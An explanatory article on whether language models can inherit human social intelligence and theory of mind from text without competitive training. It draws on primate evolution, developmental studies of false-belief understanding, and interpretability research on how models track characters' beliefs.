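# Whether language models can inherit human social intelligence from text without competitive training

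## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and developers then turn them into assistants that converse, negotiate and play games. Artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether such a model can acquire human social intelligence from text alone, without competing against other agents in training. Social intelligence is skill in dealing with others, which includes cooperating, bargaining, persuading, deceiving and noticing deception. Much of it depends on theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do.

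The argument for competition comes from biology. Many researchers think that humans became clever largely because they lived among other clever humans, and some infer that machines will also need rivals and partners to develop general intelligence. A language model might instead acquire this intelligence by learning to write like the people who wrote its training text, since they already had it.

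### The social intelligence hypothesis

The social intelligence hypothesis is the view that primate, and especially human, intelligence evolved largely to cope with other members of the group. In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) asked why apes reason well in the laboratory when their daily work in the wild seems to need little reasoning. A chimpanzee, for example, learns to fish for termites by trial and error or by copying an older animal. Humphrey's answer was that apes need intelligence to deal with each other. Each animal gains from keeping the group together and also from outmanoeuvring others within it, so it has to work out what they will do from evidence that is fleeting, ambiguous and liable to change as a result of its own actions. He compared this to chess, where a player thinks through possible moves and replies. Because the rivals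 belong to the same breeding population, any heritable gain in intelligence spreads and raises the standard for everyone. Humphrey called this a ratchet and guessed that it would continue until social manoeuvring took up more time than the animals could spare.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later developed the idea as Machiavellian intelligence, with rivalry at its centre. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) say that tactical deception became its defining feature. They also raise a difficult question for it: if life in a group mostly means being exploited by others, why do primates live in close groups at all? Humphrey's own version put less weight on rivalry. He thought that a social animal, unlike a chess player, partly adopts its partner's goals as its own, which he called sympathy, and that the main job of creative intellect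 was to hold society together. In arguments that rely on this hypothesis, "competition" is therefore shorthand for life among others who are rivals on some matters and allies on others.

### Autocurricula

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind applied the idea to machine learning in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). They observe that a lone learner becomes only as clever as its surroundings require. They imagine a solitaire version of Go in which one player tries to surround as much of a 19-by-19 board as possible with black stones. Once a learner finds the best solution, which is to line the edge, it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Researchers who train lone agents must keep building new environments by hand, a bottleneck that Leibo and colleagues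 call the "problem problem".

Leibo and colleagues propose the autocurriculum as a solution. This is a sequence of increasingly hard tasks that arises because each learner must adapt to other learners who are improving. When one player finds a winning strategy, the other has a new problem that nobody had to design. (Their own definition is slightly wider, covering any self-generated sequence of challenges, whether or not they get harder.) Tasks do not automatically get harder. In games that resemble rock-paper-scissors, learners can cycle through the same few strategies indefinitely. Leibo and colleagues think humans escaped such cycles because they have an exceptionally long cultural memory, which let one innovation build on another. On that account, culture preserved solutions to the problems that competition created, and a good part of what it preserved is in writing.

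OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment remains the clearest picture of an autocurriculum at work. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Any agent could drag an object or lock it in place. The hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. For the first 40 per cent of each game the seekers could not move. Nothing in the rewards encouraged anyone to touch the boxes. The agents simply played one another, and six strategies appeared in turn:

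1. Seekers chase, and hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pull boxes together into a shelter and lock them.
3. Some 75 million games later, seekers use a ramp to jump into the shelter.
4. Within another 10 million games, hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
5. By 380 million games in all, seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The simulated physics permit this, because an agent can push itself along while it grips the box under its feet.
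6. Hiders lock all the boxes before they build.

Baker and colleagues had expected the series to stop at the fourth strategy. A simple rule for winning thus led the agents to learn skills that no one had specified, which is the strongest argument for training by competition. It is less clear how well those skills transfer. On several separate tests of abilities such as navigation and construction, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or finished higher than agents trained from scratch, but the differences were not drastic. The progression also depended on the training conditions. When the researchers varied the layouts less, fewer strategies emerged, and with small training batches learning never converged. The agents mostly learned to use boxes. They did divide labour within a team, but all of them ran on the same network parameters, so they only ever interacted with copies of themselves.

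### How language models learn

The hide-and-seek agents learned through reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. Specifically, they learned through self-play, in which the system plays against current or earlier copies of itself.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of mostly human-written text. This stage is called pretraining. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Repeating this step over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which will continue almost any text plausibly. All later training is called post-training. It includes instruction tuning, where the model is trained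 on example requests with good answers, as well as training on human preferences and reinforcement learning on tasks.

Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which means learning to act by copying recorded behaviour, with no reward for the result. A model trained on a negotiation transcript is scored on how well it predicts what the negotiator wrote next, regardless of the price the negotiator eventually got.

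Reinforcement learning need not involve competition, although discussions of the subject sometimes conflate the two. A model rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems learns by reinforcement, but it has no opponent that adapts to it. A developer can therefore post-train a model extensively without any competitive training.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led work on self-driving at Tesla, defended pretraining on human text as a practical substitute for evolution in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He was answering Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher who wants machines to learn from their own experience, as animals seem to. Karpathy doubts that animals do much of their learning that way. A zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth,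 too soon to have learned how by trial and error, so evolution must have built the ability in. Engineers do not know how to rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network to imitate internet documents, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution". This gives the network a good deal of knowledge and intelligence before reinforcement learning takes over.

In the years before large language models, he worked at OpenAI on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He saw that an agent that starts from nothing and presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning needs a good starting point and that text can provide one for office work, but it is not yet evidence about social skill.

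Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning, not what was learned. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every synapse, so most of what an adult knows must come from the adult's own life. Pretraining seems to give a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy granted that the point was subtle, but replied that a network in pretraining picks up facts and also, by fitting the patterns in text, forms internal procedures, such as the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. He would like to keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, which he thinks current models rely on too much.

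Social intelligence requires procedures as well as facts. A model can store the fact that people resent an insulting offer, but it needs a procedure to work out what a particular person will do next when that person has been misled about the price and has begun to suspect it. Humphrey wrote that accumulated knowledge alone will no more win at plot and counter-plot than at chess, and that people have been playing this game since they were babies. If so, a model has to get from text what people get from years of practice as well as from evolution.

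Karpathy argues for text as the starting point, but he does not conclude that competition is dispensable. In the same interview, he credited competition with driving much of the evolution of intelligence, called self-play extremely powerful, and said that language models had no convincing equivalent of it at the time. In a follow-up essay, *The space of minds*, he writes that animals devote much of their mental effort to modelling other animals and managing alliances, in a setting where failure at any task can mean death. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text, then some from task rewards and user approval, and Karpathy expects their intelligence to be patchier as a result.

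### The inheritance claim, step by step

The full argument that text can replace competition goes beyond Karpathy's, and it is easier to judge as a chain:

1. Competition, mixed with cooperation, shaped human minds.
2. Those minds left traces in what people wrote.
3. Training a network to predict the text recovers, from the traces, the abilities that made them.
4. The network can use these abilities in action, with a live partner or opponent.
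5. So nobody needs to rerun the competition.

The claim about human origins is open to challenge. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* sets the Machiavellian account of human intelligence beside one that puts learning from other people first. If the cultural account is right, the case for competitive training loses its premise, but the inheritance claim survives, because it needs only that the writers had the abilities when they wrote. If humans got much of their own intelligence by copying one another, a machine that copies them looks less strange. Arguments from evolution to AI may also be unreliable, whichever side they support. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is about whether AI abilities will make a sudden leap, but it calls the evolution of human capabilities a "bad analogy" for AI training. That would weaken both the inference that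 machines must have rivals because our ancestors did and the comparison in the phrase "crappy evolution."

Text may also hold too few traces of human social intelligence. It mostly leaves out tone of voice, glances and timing, and it omits much of the reasoning behind what people say. Humphrey would have been fairly hopeful about text, since he thought the scientific study of social interaction had not got far and ranked the contributions of Aesop and Dickens with those of the academic specialists.

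The argument depends most on the step from traces to abilities. A sceptic can grant that text is full of evidence about minds and still hold that a network predicts it from stored patterns, without inferring what another person believes. Patel's distinction between knowledge and a way of learning is relevant to this step, as is the suspicion that a model which handles familiar stories well will fail on an unfamiliar one.

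Other critics accept that a model has these abilities but doubt that it can use them. A written argument doesn't respond to its reader the way a live opponent does, and in pretraining the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own moves. It might therefore play poorly even if it can describe an excellent strategy.

Even if every earlier step holds, the conclusion faces the objection that a body of text is finite and already written, so learning from it may stop at the relationships it contains. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) argues this of fixed datasets in general. The objection bears on whether text is enough to take a model beyond the social skill of the people who wrote it, though people often also use it to deny that text is enough to match them. Leibo and colleagues' solitary Go player runs out of things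 to learn almost at once because its board is so undemanding. A learner whose environment is the written record of human dealings has far more to learn, but it could reach the writers' level of skill without ever passing it. Competing learners raise the standard for each other. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by self-play, rediscovered patterns from human expert play and later dropped some of them for new variations.

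So a model's failure to surpass people would not show that text cannot bring it up to their level. Even if a model matched people, competitive training might still improve it. "Human level" is also ambiguous, because the people who wrote the text vary in how well they deal with others. A model that equals the typical writer may still be less skilled than an experienced diplomat.

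## Which parts of human social intelligence text can carry

A model trained on text can acquire only the parts of social intelligence that people put into words or that affect what they write. The way people come to understand each other suggests which parts those are. If children learn about minds mostly through conversation, text probably contains much of the same instruction. If the ability is instead evolved and present before children can speak, writers may assume their readers have it and never explain it.

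Much of the evidence comes from false-belief tasks, which test whether someone can say where a character will look for an object that was moved while the character was away. In the Sally-Anne version, a doll, Sally, puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and Anne moves it to her own box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts. *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (Begby, 2023) reports the results of the first false-belief experiment with children. No child aged three or four passed reliably, but 57 per cent of those aged four to six did, as did 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

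### What infants and apes can do without language

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-old infants already expect people to act on false beliefs. Their experiment relied on infants' tendency to look longer at events that surprise them. As *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes it, a toy moved to a new hiding place while an actor was away. The infants looked longer when she then searched the new place than when she searched where she had left the toy. Psychologists still dispute whether the infants were tracking a belief or something simpler.

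Attempts to repeat such findings have often failed. A related method, which records whether viewers look ahead to the place where a mistaken person is about to search, has given inconsistent results even with adults. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), a study run by many laboratories, tested an easier distinction, between a person who knows something and a person who does not. The anticipatory looks of 703 adults reflected the difference, but those of 521 toddlers did not. Even the positive results may have other explanations. An infant who was following one person's belief shouldn't extend it to someone who has just arrived, yet Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, found that 16-month-olds did so. Very young infants may instead give weight to whatever other people attend to. In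 *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, nine-month-olds' memory of where an object lay shifted towards another person's view of it, an error that 18-month-olds did not make.

Great apes show some of the same abilities. They passed an anticipatory-looking test designed for infants (Krupenye et al., 2016), as Bugnyar (2017) reports in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*. Earlier experiments had found no reliable evidence that apes understood false beliefs. There is better evidence that they understand what others can see. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* cites their tendency to go after food that a dominant animal cannot see. This is a competitive skill of the kind Humphrey had in mind, and it develops without language.

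Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared young children with chimpanzees and orangutans in 2007. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but much better on social tasks such as learning from a demonstration. This suggests that people are unusually well prepared to learn from each other. It does not show how much of this preparation is inborn, since even a toddler has spent years among people who talk, point and teach.

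Humans probably start with some social predispositions, such as an interest in faces and a readiness to follow another's gaze. The case that they also start with a concept of false belief is weaker than it looked in 2005. A text-trained model gets none of this preparation directly, so it would have to reconstruct whatever it needs from descriptions or do without it.

### What children learn through language

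*The cultural evolution of mind reading* (Heyes and Frith, 2014) gives language a much larger role. It compares mind reading, another name for theory of mind, with reading print. Heyes and Frith accept that infants have inborn mechanisms that produce accurate expectations about behaviour, which they call implicit mind reading. But they argue that explicit mind reading, in which a person reasons about beliefs and can talk about them, is a skill that each generation teaches the next through speech. Parents talk about simple mental states before difficult ones, and they explain in conversation how what people think relates to what they do. *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2018) lists mind reading, along with language and imitation, among the mental mechanisms that cultural evolution has shaped.

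Deaf children provide something close to a natural experiment. At least nine in ten have hearing parents, who rarely know a sign language, so many of these children get little language in their early years. Begby describes a study by Peterson and Siegal in which 65 per cent of such children, aged 8 to 13, failed a simple false-belief test. *Signposts to Development*, by Woolfe, Want and Siegal, used pictures of thoughts to make children less likely to fail by misunderstanding the question, and still found a deficit in those who had learned to sign late. Deaf children who had signed with their deaf parents from the start did better, even after the researchers allowed for differences in grammar, spatial ability and executive function.

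Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children until the late 1970s. When a school in Managua brought deaf children together, they began to create a sign language, which later arrivals enriched. The early form had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, used this history to ask whether language promotes the understanding of false belief or merely speeds up a development that would happen anyway. In 2001 they tested eight signers from the first cohort, by then adults, and ten from the second. The signers described short videos made to elicit talk about mental states and completed a picture story by choosing one of two endings.

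Tager-Flusberg (2011) reports in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* that only signers who used signs for mental states passed the false-belief task, and all of them came from the second cohort. When Pyers and Senghas returned two years later, many of the older signers had learned such signs from younger ones and could now pass. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language contributes something that social experience alone does not. The adults already had decades of social experience before the first test, so their improvement is hard to attribute to two more years of it. However, the sample was small, and nobody assigned the signers to learn the new signs, so those who spent more time with younger signers may have gained in other ways too.

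In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested homesigners, deaf adults who have never learned a shared language and communicate through their own gestures. Each participant was first fooled by a plate of four fake biscuits and a matchbox that held a key. The participant then predicted, for a small cash reward, what a newcomer would do. To pass, they had to predict that the newcomer would choose the fake biscuits and would use the matchbox to light something.

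| Group | Passed with the fake biscuits | Passed with the matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners could easily say what another person could see, but they failed when they had to set aside their own knowledge of the trick. At least half of the hearing adults also failed each test, despite a lifetime of speaking Spanish, which suggests that the task also draws on schooling or on practice with unfamiliar people. Five of the first-cohort signers had taken a version of the task ten years before and had not improved, which does not fit well with the gains that Pyers and Senghas saw.

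Other studies disagree about which part of a person's language history matters. In *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, Morgan and Kegl tested 22 signers aged 7 to 39 and found that first access to sign by about age ten mattered more than years of use. But *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age of learning to sign did not predict scores on harder tests. In *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) tested deaf Peruvians and found that language exposure predicted one measure of false-belief understanding but not another.

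Begby denies that failing the tests shows poor social cognition. Researchers have watched people who failed them take part in activities that require close attention to what others know, such as games in which players have different roles and must keep each other alert. The homesigners, too, deal readily with family, neighbours and strangers. If Begby is right, language is responsible for the ability to reason explicitly about beliefs, not for theory of mind as a whole. This would partly support and partly weaken the inheritance claim, because text is likely to be rich in explicit reasoning, but much of the social ability people use every day seems to develop without language.

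Replying to Strickland and Jacob in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, Frith similarly distinguishes implicit mind reading, which predicts from moment to moment what a person will do, from explicit mind reading, which explains and justifies actions. Culture affects the two kinds differently. Japanese children pass verbal false-belief tests later than Western children and tend to explain a mistaken search by the situation or by social rules, but they show no delay when they only have to point to what the character will do. Written explanations therefore carry a culture's habits of explaining behaviour, which may differ from how its members predict it. A model could learn to give explanations that people find satisfying and still be mediocre at predicting what they will do.

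### Motives and feelings

People do not seem to need language to want company, resent an insult or care who wins. The homesigners sought out others even though they had never shared a language with them. The sympathy Humphrey described does not depend on words either, since a person who feels it does not have to be told why a friend's loss matters.

Text contains many descriptions of states such as jealousy and pride. A model can learn from novels and letters that jealous people check up on their partners and that proud people refuse help, and it can use this to predict what a jealous character will write next without being jealous itself. When a tenant haggles because the rent is due, that pressure explains every offer, but the transcript records only the offers.

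The absence of motives may also make mental states harder to learn about. Heyes and Frith suggest that children understand desires before beliefs because they are constantly trying to satisfy their own desires. A network in pretraining has no comparable experience, so it must learn what wanting is from how people write about it.

Autism research suggests that knowing about minds differs from attending to them unprompted. Some autistic people pass explicit false-belief tests but do not look in advance at the place where a mistaken person will search. Tager-Flusberg notes that autistic children with good language skills rarely mention thoughts and beliefs in ordinary conversation. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, commenting on Strickland and Jacob's article, argues that autistic people can reason about minds but do so less often and less reliably. Whether or not he is right, knowing the words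 for mental states does not guarantee that a person will use them unprompted.

### What the written record contains

Any division between what text records well and what it records badly is a matter of judgement, but the evidence suggests one roughly like this:

| Component | What text contains | How well text records it |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of belief, desire and intention | Constant use in fiction, news, gossip and court judgments | Well |
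| Social scripts | Dialogue, letters and advice on how to apologise, complain or refuse | Well |
| Strategies | Histories, memoirs, manuals and commentary on games | Well, with a bias towards memorable cases |
| Explicit reasoning about others | Arguments about what someone knew and why they acted | Well |
| Timing | Words, usually without the pauses and glances between them | Poorly |
| Tacit bargaining skill | Offers and final terms, rarely each side's private limit | Poorly |
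| Concealed intentions | Lies that mostly look like any other statement | Poorly, except in fiction and after exposure |
| Drives | Descriptions of feelings and their effects | As description only |

Fiction partly makes up for the difficulty with concealed intentions. A novelist can show a liar's words alongside the liar's thoughts, which nobody can see in real life, and a court case may do something similar afterward. But these sources only cover lies that an author invented or an investigator uncovered. A successful lie usually stays in the record as if it were true, so text gives a skewed picture of how good liars behave.

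In bargaining, similarly, an experienced negotiator may sense that the other side is close to giving way but be unable to explain how they can tell, and so can't write the skill down. A model might still learn some of it, because it affects which offers the negotiator makes and when, but the model would have to infer it from many exchanges in which nobody stated their reasons. Poor records of timing matter less if the model negotiates by written message, where neither side can see or hear the other.

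### The nativist objection

The inheritance claim is strongest if Heyes is right that people get their explicit understanding of minds through language, because a text-trained model would then be using much the same channel. This is close to Alison Gopnik's view of language models as a cultural technology. The match is imperfect, though, because pretraining has no equivalent of a parent who adapts what they say to what a child already understands and can point to the person they are talking about.

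Strickland and Jacob are nativists, who hold that the basic ability to read minds is inborn. They point out that no known culture has healthy adults who cannot attribute beliefs and desires, whereas writing is only about 5,000 years old. They mainly argue that the cultural account is circular, because to learn from a teacher, a child must recognise that the teacher means to convey something, which already requires mind reading. They say stories can't supply the ability either, since a child needs it to follow *Little Red Riding Hood*. Heyes replied that animals and people learn a great deal from others without grasping any intention to teach, and that a skill can build on itself from small beginnings. According to *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, nativists have trouble explaining how much mind reading varies between cultures and how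 often it goes wrong, while the purely cultural account has the opposite problem.

The circularity argument does not apply directly to a language model, because pretraining works whether or not the network recognises that anybody meant to teach it something. Sperber's objection applies more widely. To represent Leila's belief that the cat is on the mat, a learner has to represent a representation, and he knows of no account of how a learner without that capacity could acquire it. He compares the problem to teaching colour to an animal that sees in black and white. Language models test this objection because nobody builds the capacity into them. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that the statistics of language account for some sensitivity to what a character knows, but not for as much as humans show.

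Nativism could also be true of children without being true of every possible learner. Even then, it would weaken the inheritance claim, because writers leave out what they expect readers to supply. *Little Red Riding Hood* doesn't need to explain that the girl walks up to the bed because she thinks the wolf is her grandmother. A child with an inborn grasp of belief fills that in, but a model has to work it out from other texts that do explain such behavior.

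## How predicting text can teach a model about minds

Pretraining adjusts a network's weights only to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the text. It doesn't explicitly require the network to work out what characters believe. A model could still learn about minds if doing so improves its predictions and training doesn't produce the same improvement in an easier way.

### The prediction loss

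For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and p is the probability the model gave it based on all the preceding tokens. The loss is therefore the average of minus log p(next token | preceding text). With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, a token given one in a thousand has a loss of about 10 bits, and a token given a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

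No model can get the loss to zero, because people could often have written something else. The expected loss is the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor, plus the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can shrink only the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation. A model therefore gets the lowest loss by reproducing the whole mix of what people write, including their mistakes.

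Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the loss defines a good prediction but not what the network computes to make one. Sceptics often infer from the simplicity of this objective that the model has merely memorised patterns, which Keller and Eisenmann consider a misunderstanding of optimisation.

### Hidden causes of text

Much of what determines the next word in a text isn't stated in the text. A woman writing a letter who thinks her brother has drowned will refer to him in the past tense and won't ask when he is coming home. A reader who works out what she believes can predict many of the letter's later sentences.

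In symbols, let z stand for the hidden state of affairs behind a text, such as what its writer believes. Then

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(z | text so far) × p(next token | z, text so far)

where the sum runs over every possible z. The first factor is an inference about the writer, and the second is what such a writer would put next. A model that gets the left-hand side exactly right predicts as well as one that infers z, but it need not have z stored anywhere. The reason to expect that it does is economy. Almost no long passage occurs twice, so a network cannot simply look up what followed last time. It needs a compact summary of the passage that helps with many different continuations, and the writer's beliefs are a good candidate.

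In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treats each document as the work of a writer who has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and then writes. The model is trained only on the writing. Andreas claims that models, in predicting the next word, sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of people in the text. He also claims that these representations then affect what the model generates, much as a person's state of mind affects what they write. In one of his examples, a model must continue a text whose writer has just said that rutabagas are sentient and is about to give the best evidence. Hardly any training documents discuss this, so a plausible continuation requires guessing what else someone with such an odd belief would believe.

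Andreas demonstrated both claims on an artificial encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one list of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything on both lists, even where the lists contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who picks propositions at random from those they believe, and the articles aren't labeled by author type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article by an A-type author does not, so the network can predict better if it infers the author's type.

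A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type for 98 per cent of new articles, which may be about the best accuracy possible. If each token is one proposition and the lists are equally long and do not overlap, an O-type author will pick all five propositions from the same list one time in 16 and look just like an A-type or B-type author. That alone would cap accuracy at about 98 per cent. Andreas could also control the network by starting it in the average state for A-type articles, after which it generated A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

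Real text sometimes has a similar structure. Andreas describes an experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. It predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing its value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

However, a reviewer's attitude is a fairly easy hidden cause to find because it affects nearly every sentence, while a character's false belief may affect only one word in a long story. Andreas warns that systems that learn hidden variables without labels often learn the wrong ones. The argument therefore shows that representing beliefs would be useful, but not that training will produce such representations.

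### What it is worth to track a belief

The loss makes it possible to estimate how useful. Take stories like Sally's, and suppose that the text names the place the character remembers 80 per cent of the time. In the other 20 per cent it names the new place, perhaps because somebody has told her about the move. A model that ignores belief and guesses evenly between the two places pays 1 bit whichever word comes. A model that knows the 80 per cent pays, on average,

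−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

Predicting the true 80–20 split instead of guessing evenly saves 0.28 bits, the KL divergence of the even guess from the true split. If, for illustration, one token in 100,000 is of this kind, the average saving over all text is about 0.000003 bits per token. A small network can lower its loss much more by learning grammar and common facts, so it would make sense if only large models with a lot of training learned to track beliefs.

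There is some evidence that predicting text can teach a model about minds. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) followed two families of models through pretraining. The Pythia models, which were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance on false-belief stories whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also improved little. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) improved more, late in the main stage of pretraining.

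A result in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check on the size of the saving. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that plans and runs experiments on other models. In Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, it found that one attention head, a component that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, matters a great deal for reporting beliefs. The test prompts state that someone, such as James, holds a mistaken belief and then ask what he believes. When the system set this head's output to zero, accuracy fell from 86 to 34 per cent, but perplexity on general text rose only from 7.96 to 8.05. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so the loss rose by about 0.016 bits per token.

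That is small, as the argument predicts, but it is over five thousand times the saving in the example. Beliefs may matter in more text than the example assumes, or removing the head may do some general damage. The head also quite likely helps with many passages that have nothing to do with belief. If so, rarity is a weaker reason to expect late learning, because a network can reuse a mechanism that is already useful elsewhere. The result would be more convincing if people outside the project repeated it. The task is also easier than Sally's. The prompt states James's belief, whereas the Pythia models that failed Rivière and colleagues' stories had to infer a belief from who had seen what.

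### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

A correct answer does not show how a model reached it, so researchers have also studied models' internal processing. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from these activations.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk, and trained probes on the model's attention heads to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor would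 think it was true. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 per cent accurate.

A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Zhu and colleagues therefore pushed the activations of this model and a second one, DeepSeek-7B, in various directions while each answered questions about what the characters believed. In the table, "both" is the percentage of stories for which the model answered correctly both when the character saw the change and when they missed it.

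| Direction of the push | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 95 | 31 | 47 | 73 | 37 |
| Random | 33 | 97 | 32 | 49 | 72 | 40 |
| Towards "the character thinks so" | 30 | 96 | 29 | 50 | 73 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 49 | 84 | 41 | 46 | 65 | 44 |
| Towards "the character thinks so, but it is false" | 66 | 85 | 58 | 74 | 63 | 38 |

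Steering Mistral along the direction that separates the character's view from the facts nearly doubled the share of stories on which it got both versions right. This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction. With the same steering, DeepSeek got more false-belief questions right but fewer true-belief ones, and the share of stories on which it got both right hardly changed, so the steering may only have made it more likely to call any character mistaken. Steering along the direction for the character's view alone did almost nothing in Mistral, although the probe could detect that view. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the stronger signal about the facts masked the effect.

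### How a model looks up what a character knows

Steering experiments do not reveal the intermediate steps. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced them in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that person could not have seen it being filled.

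The model marks each character, container and drink with an ordering ID, an internal label for whether it came first or second among its kind. It later uses these labels to find the answer, rather as a reader follows a page reference. Prakash and colleagues call each such retrieval a lookback. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the process runs as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations for "Carla" and "cup" hold their ordering IDs.
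2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of these IDs sit at the word "coffee", together with the ID of the drink itself. This ties Carla, the cup and the second drink together.
3. Other copies travel from the question to the last token of the prompt. There, attention matches them to the copies at "coffee" and brings back the drink's ID. This is the binding lookback. The last token now holds something like "second drink", but not yet the word.
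4. Between layers 52 and 56, the last token uses that ID to fetch "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

To test whether the activations play these roles, the researchers ran the model on two stories and copied activations from one run into the other. In the original story, the right answer is coffee, the second drink. The other story reverses the order and uses new drinks, so the right answer is tea, the first drink. When they copied the last token's activations from layers after 56 into the original story's run, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so those activations already carried the word. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. These activations must therefore have carried the drink's position rather than the word, as the researchers had predicted.

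A third lookback operates when the story includes a statement that one character can observe the other. The model creates another label at that sentence, and at later tokens it uses the label in layers 24 to 31 to retrieve information about the observed character. Copying only the sentence's activations or only the later tokens' activations in these layers had no effect, but copying both changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Prakash and colleagues are less sure exactly what the model retrieves here.

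The experiment used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so it explains only the model's successes. The model had also been through post-training, so the result cannot show that pretraining alone built the mechanism. Each character fills a different container, so no character holds a false belief, and the stories mainly test whether the model can track who knows what.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied such conflicts, mostly in base models. A prompt might say that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is actually red. They found that the model holds the colour in one small set of directions in its activations, the slot. When it reaches the question, it uses another small set, the router, to select whose version to report. The slot is not specific to beliefs, since directions they had found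 by changing the model's answers about Anna's belief changed its answers about reality almost as strongly.

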